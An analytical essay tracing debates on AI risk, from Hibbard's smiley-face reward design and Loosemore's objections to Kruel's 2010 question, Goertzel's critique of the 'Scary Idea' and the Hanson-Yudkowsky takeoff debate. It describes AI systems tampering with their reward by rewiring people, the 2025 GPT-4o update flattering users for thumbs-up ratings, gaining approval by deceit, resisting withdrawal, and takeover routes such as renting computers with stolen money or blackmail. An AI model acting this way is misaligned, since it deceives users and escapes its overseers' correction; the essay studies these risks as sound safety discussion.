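Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because human agreement had become the new proxy. Instead of pictures of smiles, the machine could make tiny loudspeakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

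Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the proposal. It would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the machine would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. It would also combine people's happiness in a way that didn't reward changing the number of people, and use a detailed model of what makes each person happy in the long run. Yudkowsky called this rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic* and said it missed his criticism, but he offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply.

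Hibbard had some reason to be dissatisfied. He asked whether Yudkowsky was claiming that reinforcement learning must always lead to an unfriendly machine, and he never got a proof. Yudkowsky had shown that training on labelled examples gives no guarantee about unfamiliar cases, which is much weaker than showing that the galaxy will fill up with smiley faces. But Hibbard had no learning method that provided this guarantee, and was relying on future machines to have one.

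*Magical Categories* also made an objection that applies even if the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. Once the machine was powerful enough, it would fix people's faces into permanent smiles and then start copying them. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this, because the machine would already be right that the faces were smiling.

### What Hibbard later accepted

Hibbard eventually agreed that his proposal was dangerous, for a reason close to that last one. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He said he had repeated the mistake in the versions he published in 2004 and 2008. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the admission and includes a drawing of a machine performing brain surgery on a man so that the machine gets its reward whether or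 not it helps him.

Hibbard didn't credit Yudkowsky with finding the error. He cited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on the mathematics of ideal agents and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, both of which describe machines that tamper with the source of their reward. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, and said that his admission of the "true error" had made it moot.

Hibbard corrected his proposal in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). Suppose that people can rate any possible future from 0 to 1. Under the old proposal, the machine in effect scored a future by how the people living in it would rate it, so it could raise the score by changing the people. The new formula scores a future by how people would rate it now. Suppose surgery would leave a woman delighted with everything. She might rate her life at 1 afterwards, but rate that future at only 0.05 today. The machine would operate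 under the old proposal but not under the new formula. Hibbard also counted only people who are already alive, so that the machine couldn't improve its score by creating new people who were easy to please.

This leaves the problem of finding out what people value now. Hibbard noticed that this problem is circular, because it takes a powerful AI to learn human values accurately, but such an AI is safe only if it already has them. He proposed starting with a system that watches people and builds a model of them but cannot act. A second system would act, scoring possible futures by asking the simulated people in the model to rate them.

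The plan depends on how accurate the model is, and the book mostly assumes that a highly capable machine will make it accurate. The book also admits that even with all the resources in the universe, nobody could compute the equations exactly, so any real machine would need to approximate them. Yudkowsky's earlier worry about unfamiliar cases applies here too, since the simulated people would have to judge worlds unlike any that real people have seen. Hibbard was more hopeful. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, that a paper Muehlhauser had co-written was too pessimistic about machines learning human values. His reason was that people are good at learning what others value.

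Hibbard was competent, worried about safety and in correspondence with his severest critic, yet he took eleven years to find a flaw that now seems simple, which suggests the danger is hard to see. Years of arguing about smiley faces had not convinced him, but he accepted the flaw after others had described it mathematically, and he then published a correction. The institute whose guidelines he had attacked in 2003 gave that paper a prize, as he recalled in a 2019 article comparing the paper with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. He doesn't seem to have needed a rare kind of mind to see the problem.

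### Would the machine know what its makers meant?

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, found Hibbard's 2006 reply to Yudkowsky quite reasonable. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he extended the charge of self-contradiction to a family of scenarios. In one, a machine makes people happy by rewiring their brains so that they enjoy sitting quietly in jars. If a person proposed this, he wrote, we would question their sanity, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

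Loosemore argued that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it sometimes has to stop reasoning before it has finished. When its programmers protested that the jars were not what they meant, it would have strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. It could ignore them only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question. He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and said that no machine aware of its own fallibility could hold it consistently. He expected such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

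A reader using the name Furcas replied, in a comment on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, that Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't depend on the doctrine. Furcas argued that the machine doesn't have to be certain of its conclusions and can take full account of the information in the protests. Loosemore answered there that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he had criticised, had told him in person that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs they were discussing.

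Furcas is right about the smiley-face machine. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that its programmers wanted happy people, not pictures of smiles. It compares a plan that would make everyone smile, worth 8 billion points, with one that would fill a cubic metre with pictures, worth 10¹⁸ points. Its belief about the programmers is true but affects neither score, because they built it to count smiles, not to do what they meant. It may also doubt whether its equipment will work or whether people will stop it, but none of these doubts changes its goal.

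Knowing what someone wants is different from caring about it, so a more intelligent AI won't necessarily care about what its programmers wanted. A con man has to understand his victim's hopes well to exploit them. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted".

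Loosemore's expectation that the machine would repair itself has another problem. In his 2012 paper, Hibbard mentions work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and a proof of his own, which show that under certain assumptions a machine that maximises a score won't choose to change how it scores things. Loosemore's prediction was also about machines that maximise a score. If a machine that counts smiles started to value happiness instead, it would produce fewer smiles, so by its current standard the change would be a mistake.

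Loosemore's question about programmer approval is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks with the programmers, but objected that the machine might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. Yudkowsky's objection holds if approval is just one more thing to maximise, but a machine that needs permission for every action would also need permission to rewire anyone. A safe design of this sort may be possible, although its builders would still have to prevent the machine from getting permission by deceit.

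Loosemore also doubted that anyone would build a human-level AI around a single explicit goal. He preferred systems in which many simple parts adjust to one another under a large number of weak constraints, and he gave the world's roughly seven billion people as existing examples. People support his claim that such systems can be intelligent, but they are weaker evidence that such systems are safe, since some people commit murder.

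### Understanding and flattery in language models

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, look more like Loosemore's systems than like a machine built around one explicit goal. They support part of what he and Hibbard said. A chatbot asked how to make party guests happy suggests food and music, and it can explain why a heap of smiley-face stickers would miss the point. It learned this from a vast amount of human writing, without being given rules for what counts as happiness. This is close to what Hibbard predicted in 2006, that a capable machine would classify things roughly as people do, and it makes the bare smiley-face story less plausible than it was then.

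An episode in 2025 supports the other side. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. On 2 May, the company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

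This was a small version of Hibbard's 2001 design, with a thumbs-up in place of a smile. OpenAI wanted to help its users, but it measured whether they were pleased. The model could have explained what flattery is and why it is bad for people, but it flattered users anyway because its training had rewarded it for pleasing them.

In this episode, unlike in the smiley-face scenario, anyone could read the flattery on the screen, and the model had no way to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it. The case is good evidence that competent engineers can easily give a machine the wrong goal by mistake, but no evidence that they would be unable to correct the mistake. Russell and LeCun argued in 2019 about whether a more capable machine would try to prevent its own withdrawal.

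Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the update, and released it. Such a trial is poor at detecting flattery, because people tend to like being flattered.

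## Kruel's question of 2010: why were so few experts alarmed?

Hibbard and Loosemore knew enough about machine learning to argue with Yudkowsky on technical points, but Alexander Kruel said he didn't. In August 2010, under the name XiXiDu, he posted a question on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Kruel could follow much of the reasoning there, and he was already giving money to the Singularity Institute. But he couldn't tell whether its claims were true or only consistent with one another, like the events in a good novel. He had previously believed things that made sense but turned out to be wrong.

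Kruel asked why, if the danger was real, Yudkowsky was the only even slightly well-known person acting on it. Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all wrote about superhuman machines, but none was using all his influence to warn people or giving everything he had to the institute. Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and the AI theorist Gary Drescher hadn't shown their support either. Educated people Kruel knew outside the site thought there were too many open questions to put this risk ahead of nearer ones.

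Kruel wanted evidence from outside the argument, such as research by people with no tie to the institute. He wanted the institute to write down its probabilities, with the variables and data behind them, so readers could check them. He also wanted independent experts to review its work, because it was asking for large donations and, as far as he could see, nobody outside it had inspected its reasoning.

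His post drew more than 600 comments. One commenter pointed out that nobody sane would test the main claim by experiment, since the experiment might destroy the world. That fairly answers a demand for direct proof, but parts of the argument can be tested safely. A commenter called gwern offered some evidence for the first part, that machines can outdo people. The chess program Rybka had a rating of 3265, while Garry Kasparov had peaked at 2851. Under the usual rating formula, Rybka would take about 92 per cent of the points in a match against Kasparov at his peak.

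Kruel said this was closer to what he wanted than anything else he had been given. He still didn't think winning at chess was a sign that a machine could overpower people, which was reasonable in 2010, when a chess program could do nothing else. Another commenter, soreff, doubted that more intelligence always brings much better results. If each attempt at a task has a random result, the number of record-breaking results grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A thousand attempts produce about seven records on average, and a million produce about fourteen.

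### What the experts' silence meant

Some of the people Kruel named had spoken about the danger. Vinge had listed human extinction as a possibility in 1993, and Minsky had described to Yudkowsky in 2000 a machine that kills people so that it can finish a proof. Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, reported that Hanson had given him an estimate of about 1 per cent for the chance that a small group's AI would shoot ahead and take over the world. Hanson expected to settle on a figure between 1 and 50 per cent for the chance that AI would end humanity in any way. He thought the danger was worth some work, but he wasn't behaving as Kruel expected someone who believed in it to behave.

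Others had reasons to keep quiet. The philosopher David Chalmers thought human-level AI by 2100 somewhat more likely than not, and an intelligence explosion after that quite likely. According to one reply to Kruel, Chalmers would probably not have spoken about this for some time if the institute hadn't invited him to its conference in 2009. He described a stigma that came from science fiction and the early failures of AI research. According to the same reply, some AI researchers feared that talk of remote dangers would turn the public against their field, as had happened with genetically modified crops.

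Kruel had also cited the unconcern of Charles Stross, a British novelist who had written stories about runaway AI. Some commenters thought Stross was unconcerned because he had concluded that nobody could control such a machine, so worrying was pointless.

Experts' silence is still some evidence against the danger. Suppose an expert who knows the subject has a 20 per cent chance of speaking out if the danger is serious and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. One expert's silence is then weak evidence, because silence is likely either way. Six silent experts, each deciding independently, would lower a 50 per cent belief in the danger to about 26 per cent. But experts who fear the same stigma don't decide independently, so the real drop should be smaller. Kruel's six also included people who had spoken out.

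Specialists in other disasters took the risk more seriously than his question implied. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in 2008, the median participant gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 19 per cent chance of extinction from any cause. The conference attracted people who already worried about disasters, which probably raised the figures, although Shulman noted that most of them worked on dangers other than AI.

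Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this with members of the institute in 2011. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he knew little about AI research, so he looked at how people better placed to judge the institute's arguments had responded. The famous ones mostly ignored the arguments, and those he knew personally tended to share his doubts about the institute's work. The institute's representatives cited Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay looking for someone with a good rebuttal. He found no one and became a donor. His search is some evidence for the institute's arguments, but people who have dismissed an idea without studying it are unlikely to have a good rebuttal ready, even if the idea is wrong.

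Karnofsky also said that if the institute's members had "rare insights", they should be able to turn them into achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or successful products. Its representatives said they were trying to publish more, but feared that releasing general knowledge about building AI would help someone build a dangerous one. He suggested they could prove themselves in harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation. His test is fair for people who say they can build a safe AI, which was the institute's long-term plan, but less fair as a test of whether they can see a danger, because that takes less skill than avoiding it.

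### Yudkowsky's two answers

Yudkowsky told Kruel's supporters that "the positive arguments are simple" and that the danger took a sentence or two to state. Only the rebuttals were long, he said, because people kept inventing objections and flawed reasoning could produce an endless number of them.

Yudkowsky also said that he first needed to know whether Kruel had done the reading, because anyone who hadn't read enough to notice that Stross "isn't in our league" would naturally not trust the institute. Kruel had cited the site's confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as an example of building on weak foundations. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world. Yudkowsky thought it was obviously true, and suggested that a reader who knew his essays on it and still couldn't see this might not be intelligent enough to follow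 the site's arguments.

These answers conflict. If the case for danger is simple in a way that helps newcomers, they should be able to judge it without reading hundreds of essays, having unusual intelligence, or first learning which novelists to disregard. One can partly reconcile the answers, because a short proof may be correct even if it takes a book to answer every crank who attacks it. But a short proof is little help to a reader who can't tell the cranks from the competent critics. A commenter called CronoDAS pointed out that a cunning enough arguer can make a seemingly decisive case for almost anything.

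Shulman, who agreed with Yudkowsky about AI, called the remark about intelligence rude and thought it was mistaken. He had recently met someone with very high test scores who knew the arguments for many worlds and rejected them. He thought people differ in their willingness to follow an argument to a strange conclusion, and that this willingness isn't the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky later apologised to Kruel for assuming he wanted an excuse not to help.

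That month, writers on the same site disputed whether one may judge an argument by the people who make it. *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), by the LessWrong user multifoliaterose, criticised Yudkowsky for apparently believing that he was close to being the most important person in history. The writer thought that nobody could reasonably believe this without having already visibly changed the world's fate. Yudkowsky replied that learning how to build a friendly AI requires thinking about friendly AI, and that the psychology of its advocates gives no information about it.

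His reply is an objection to treating the psychology as proof. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky could still be much less likely to be right about his own importance, because he belonged to the class of people who believe this about themselves and haven't visibly changed the world. The commenter left open whether that outweighed the evidence about the danger of AI and how few people were working on it. Someone who can check the technical argument should do so and ignore the personalities. Kruel couldn't check it, so the behaviour of people who could was among the best evidence he had. In a note added in 2014, multifoliaterose regretted the essay's tone and wrote that its criticisms no longer applied to the institute.

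### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky said the simple arguments were mostly antipredictions. An antiprediction sounds bold but only denies that the outcome will fall in one narrow range. One example is the claim that a dart thrown at random at a globe won't land in Belgium. Belgium covers about 0.006 per cent of the earth's surface, so the claim requires no special knowledge of darts, and anyone who disputes it needs a strong argument.

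Yudkowsky gave two examples about AI. The first is that most possible artificial minds would think faster or slower than humans, and the slow ones that never speed up will not matter, so the ones that matter will be fast. The second is that most possible minds are not friendly to people, and the methods that people find intuitive for creating a friendly one fail.

Several commenters objected to how he counted. One argued that most possible artificial minds are neither friendly nor unfriendly, and that his claims looked like antipredictions only when compared with the robots of science fiction. Kruel thought a machine with a faulty design would most likely do something limited, or nothing at all. Most possible computer programs are useless, so if one counts programs instead of minds, the typical result is a crash.

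A deeper difficulty is that engineers don't pick designs at random. A donor called Rain compared friendly AI to a laptop, and said that randomly chosen matter is far more likely to form useless lumps. That is true, but factories make laptops every day. Suppose a mind is friendly only if its builders get 100 yes-or-no choices right. If every combination is equally likely, the chance of a friendly mind is about one in 10³⁰. If the builders get each choice right 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 37 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, it is about one in 38,000. The number of possible minds is the same in each case, and the chance of a friendly one depends almost entirely on how good the builders are.

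This objection is weaker against the example about speed, because builders have no reason to aim for human speed and good reasons to exceed it. Shulman noted that the first AI as clever as a person might still need an enormous amount of hardware just to think as fast as one. Another commenter pointed to Amdahl's law, which describes how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for something that can't be hurried, such as a chemical reaction, even an infinitely fast mind can finish the project only ten times faster.

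The argument about goals therefore depends mostly on the second half of Yudkowsky's claim, that intuitive methods fail. This is a claim about engineers, and anyone can check it against their record.

### The argument from ordinary error

A commenter in a related thread made the case from that record, without any theory of possible minds. He argued that all programmers write programs that do things they didn't intend, and that the best ones know this about themselves. Telling a machine what one wants is still programming, even if the machine is intelligent. Someone who builds a powerful machine that acts on its own should therefore expect to give it at least one instruction that means something other than what they had in mind. He challenged doubters to name one person whose programs had never surprised them.

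If he is right, anyone who has spent an afternoon programming can see that a blunder is likely, so it takes no rare insight. He illustrated the point with the doubtful story of the neural network and the tanks, but almost any commercial software would have worked as an example.

Kruel replied that faulty software usually fails to do its job. He argued that the disaster requires builders skilled enough to make a machine that understands the world and improves itself, yet so careless that they can't tell it where to stop. He expected self-improvement to be hard to achieve and easy to limit. He asked why engineers who can explain to a machine what a paperclip is can't tell it to make ten.

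Another commenter answered with the example of the buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. An attacker can sometimes use the excess to take control of the computer. Programs with this error work well enough that companies release them, and it has caused many security failures. Testing tends to catch the faults that make a product useless, so the faults that remain at release are disproportionately ones that still let the product work. That weakens Kruel's point, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal could pass the same tests as a machine with the right one.

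The challenge to name a faultless programmer sets too high a standard, though. Fallible people write aircraft software, but it rarely causes crashes, because engineers find and correct most of the serious errors in time. The argument from ordinary error shows how easily people could build a dangerous AI by mistake, but programmers' record of fixing bugs gives some reason to hope that they could correct the mistake.

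### Multiplying the steps

Kruel compared the institute's case to a castle in the air, with each conclusion resting on others that nobody had tested. A commenter who agreed with him asked whether each step in the argument was so close to certain that the whole argument was too.

Doubts about each step compound, as they did for the four steps of the basic argument. If each of the five steps has a probability of 90 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, that falls to 33 per cent, and at 60 per cent each, to 8 per cent.

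This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, or at least that each figure already takes the earlier steps into account. Often neither is true. A person may doubt that machines will ever outplan people, but think that the later steps would probably follow if machines did. If that person gives the first step 60 per cent and each of the other four 90 per cent, given the steps before it, the conclusion has a probability of 39 per cent. Using 60 per cent for every step counts the same doubt repeatedly.

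The same commenter suggested another reply, that the case might rest on several arguments and hold even if some of them fail. A machine might get the wrong goal from a programming error, a badly chosen reward or a maker who wants something terrible. If these were three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 33 per cent, the chance of at least one would be about 70 per cent. But the routes aren't fully independent either, since all of them need a very capable machine. If each route has five steps, each with a probability of 80 per cent, and the routes share only the first three, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 49 per cent.

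Shulman noticed that sceptics want to hear exactly how an AI disaster would happen, but every detail added to a story makes it less likely. Kruel had asked how an AI without advanced nanotechnology could threaten anyone. Shulman gave him several possibilities, such as renting computers with stolen money and paying or blackmailing people to do its work. Each of these is less probable than the general claim that a clever machine would find some way. But without a plausible example, the general claim is hard to distinguish from a guess.

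This arithmetic doesn't give the true probability, but it shows why Kruel needed stated figures. Without them, he couldn't tell whether he and the institute disagreed about one step or all of them. He later asked AI researchers such questions in a series of interviews. In October 2010, Ben Goertzel published an essay on why he rejected the institute's central claim.

### The case for urgency

Donors heard an argument for acting even if the danger was uncertain. Everyone might die, and then no later generations would be born. Making an AI safe might take decades of preparation, and nobody knew how many decades were left. People killed by the first bad machine could not try again. Vladimir Nesov, who had sided with Yudkowsky against Shane Legg in 2008, argued that the work should begin at once even if general AI was a thousand years away, because nobody could guarantee it was that far off.

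The reasoning uses expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky advised donors to discount each charity's promised good by the chance that its claims were false, and then give everything to the one with the highest expected benefit per dollar. Kruel had difficulty applying this because he had no estimate of that chance.

The estimated cost of each life saved by the institute depends far more on whether its work would help than on any plausible disagreement about the danger. If the risk was 5 per cent, as the 2008 conference put it, and ten years of work had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that was otherwise coming, the work would save 350 of the seven billion people alive, on average. The institute spent about $500,000 a year, so each life would cost roughly $14,000. If the chance of success was one in a billion, each would cost $14 million.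 Karnofsky's main doubt was whether the work would help. He accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but wasn't convinced that it had the right team or approach.

A commenter called whpearson argued against starting safety work early, comparing it to keeping an aircraft stable. Aeroplanes need tails and ailerons, while helicopters need tail rotors, so it makes sense to find out which kind of machine can fly before designing the parts that steady it. If AI develops slowly, people can learn what sort of safety they need by experimenting with weak systems. Nesov answered that, whatever kind of machine people build, they must work out what they want from the future.

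Critics saw a resemblance to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly loss. In the comments on *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, one reader parodied the institute's appeal as that of a preacher who warns that doom is coming soon and promises that those who hand over their money will save the world and live for ever. Another replied that the comparison fails on an important point, because Pascal's God rewards only believers, while people who gave nothing would also survive if someone else prevented an asteroid strike or an AI disaster.

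That addresses the charge of selfishness, but not the worry about tiny probabilities. Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He called this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and promises an unimaginably large benefit. However little the victim believes him, the stranger can always promise more to make up for it. The institute's representatives agreed that this was a bad reason to donate and said they didn't use it themselves.

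One of Kruel's commenters came close to using it when he suggested that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁸ might justify a person's whole effort. For the people alive in 2010, that would save an average of seven billionths of a life, so his case depended on counting vast numbers of people who might live later. A person who gives the danger a 5 per cent chance, and thinks good research could remove a noticeable part of it, doesn't need such reasoning, since people buy fire insurance against much smaller risks.

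Knowing that the stakes are enormous also isn't enough to decide how to act. In the discussion of Kruel's post, multifoliaterose argued that the institute might be making extinction more likely, partly by giving the subject a bad name, and suggested that money for preventing asteroid strikes might do more good. Rain thought the institute's work contributed a little to both unfriendly and friendly AI, but donated because he expected it to contribute more to friendly AI. If the two effects were equal, the expected value of a donation would be zero, however many lives were at stake.

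## Goertzel's and Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover, 2008 to 2012

Ben Goertzel knew enough about AI to judge the Singularity Institute's claims, as Kruel wanted somebody to do, but he wasn't an outsider. In 2008 the institute helped pay for the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI, and for a while he held the title of director of research there. He was still an adviser in 2010, when he wrote about OpenCog on his blog. People who shared the institute's views filled the comments. Several hoped the project would fail, because they thought a general AI without a proof of friendliness would kill everyone. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

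Goertzel answered in October with an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried on its website. The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AI could do this in the worst case, and thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could too, but he objected to calling it "highly likely".

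### Four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and couldn't find the argument for the Scary Idea set out clearly anywhere. So he pieced it together himself, from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. An AI with roughly human values is therefore likely to turn quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
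3. Once a general AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved friendly will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible. But he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would make a machine reluctant to crush other minds. The young Yudkowsky had been certain of something similar, while Goertzel said he was no more sure of the idea than of its opposite.

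He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But all those forms developed in human brains. Two societies may disagree about marriage and property while both take for granted that people should have air to breathe. An AI's values could leave out something that no human society ever has. History shows only that human values survive changes made by humans, and his argument required more than that.

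Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't estimate its odds. He considered it very unlikely until some AI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual, which would give people a warning.

He had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes from a hard takeoff. He thought they would depend on features of the AI that researchers hadn't yet identified and would have to discover by experimenting with early systems.

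### Possible and likely

Goertzel wrote that showing a disaster to be possible "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". He was right, and his critics had blurred the two. But someone with no argument that a disaster is likely may also have none that it is unlikely, and Goertzel mostly said that he didn't know whether the last two premises were true. Someone equally uncertain might give a hard takeoff a 50 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50 per cent chance of ending badly. That implies a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, which is well below what the Scary Idea claims but still a terrible risk.

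Whether to accept such a risk depends partly on how much harm waiting would do. Goertzel thought it would do a lot, because many people die every day and advanced AI could help cure disease. He suggested that someone was "killing my grandma" if they held back a beneficial AI over speculative worries.

About 55 million people died in 2010, out of nearly seven billion. If a general AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, an assumption that favours Goertzel, delaying it by a year would allow about 55 million deaths. Counting only people already alive, the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. Someone who put the risk at 25 per cent should therefore wait if a year of safety work would reduce that risk by a thirtieth.

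That calculation assumes everybody waits. Goertzel thought the race to develop technology would continue whatever he did. If so, his own restraint would gain little time, as Shane Legg had argued in 2008. Goertzel was also much more worried about nasty people using early general AIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff.

He also doubted the institute's remedy, a provably safe design. A proof about a real machine depends on our understanding of physics, which keeps changing. Nobody knew how to define "friendly" as a goal precisely enough for a proof. He suspected that any mind able to run on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

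These are good reasons to doubt that researchers could ever produce the proof, but they don't make a machine built without it any safer. If the Scary Idea were true and proof were impossible, nobody could safely build a general AI.

### The institute's answer in 2012

Goertzel waited for a better argument. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, had promised to write one, but by March 2012 he hadn't. That month Goertzel complained about this to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, in an exchange published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012).

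Goertzel described a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon of the institute told the students, in his paraphrase, that a superhuman AI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its builders based it carefully on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random had effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a machine friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it with care and bring it into society. She then said he must at least admit that the risk was not zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry.

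Goertzel said he had had much the same conversation with five other people connected with the institute. He asked the institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

His reply about random minds is correct, as some of Kruel's commenters had already argued. Salamon's second answer was more defensible but supported a much weaker claim. A non-zero risk justifies some care, but not telling a man that his success will kill everyone.

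Muehlhauser largely conceded the point, saying that people at the institute commonly held the Scary Idea but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the argument formally and write up whatever he still believed. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had told Kruel's supporters that the positive arguments were simple.

One reader thought they still were, and offered a version in the comments:

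1. A hard takeoff makes an AI overwhelmingly powerful very quickly.
2. During the takeoff the AI comes to understand its own design and fixes its goals permanently.
3. Unless those goals include everything that people value, using such power to pursue them will be horrible.
4. An AI won't arrive at human values by itself. Someone has to program them in, precisely.

The reader thought that only the takeoff was speculative, and that anyone who already believed in it should find the argument irrefutable. Another reader replied that the fixing of goals was questionable too, and that nobody had given impressive technical arguments for the two claims about values.

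The claim that an AI's goals must include everything people value also doesn't distinguish between very different failures. An AI that valued human life and freedom but not music might leave people to make their own, while one that didn't value human life might kill them. Extinction follows only if the goals are wrong in a particular way, and the reader didn't show that most errors would be of that kind. Whether the goals are permanent matters more, because people could put up with many errors if they could correct them later.

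Goertzel doubted that an AI would for ever pursue a crazy goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind must do much of its work in other ways, and its goals may shift as it deals with the world. He expected it to drift away from stupid goals like this one, which he called "out of sync with the Cosmos", but admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser thought the machine would be unlikely to change a goal that it was built to pursue.

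Even if Goertzel was right about drift, it doesn't clearly help his argument. A machine that abandons its Mickey Mouse goal might take up another goal just as bad for people. And if experience can change a machine's deepest goals, it might also change the friendly-looking ones he planned to give OpenCog.

A reader who wanted to be fair to him offered humans as an example. Evolution built the human brain out of many learning mechanisms, mostly for getting food, mates and status, yet people took up painting and composing and became somewhat kind. An AI built along similar lines might do the same. Someone replied that humans being only "somewhat" friendly is a reason for caution. Humans are also the only such case. The first reader used the standard formula for estimating the chance of a repeat after one success in one trial and got two-thirds, but called the calculation embarrassingly naive.

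Other readers lost confidence in Goertzel because he had told Muehlhauser that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception are real. This is relevant to his feeling that stupid goals are out of harmony with the universe, since he was asking people to trust his intuition about that. It doesn't affect his point about random minds, which anyone can check.

### Engelbart's mouse

Neither side in 2012 said much about how fast a takeoff would be. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about it at length in blog posts in late 2008. Those posts make up most of the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise.

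Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that are very good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to improve other tools, he wrote, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

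Of the people Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, had come closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people could use computers to make better tools, then use those tools to make still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text on which the web later relied. Although it is hard to imagine a better head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

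Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up in a large community of makers and users. A secret project has to find all of them by itself. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to overtake the world when Engelbart's team had not come close to doing so.

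He then listed what affects how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. Secrecy and large early advantages widen the gap, while leaks, common standards and trade between rivals narrow it. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth. Farming and industry produced less lopsided results, he thought mainly because information had become much easier to copy. He took this as a good sign for the future.

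Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and proposed several more. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. He thought it helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the term, and didn't see why past success should help AIs more than it helps human teams with tools.

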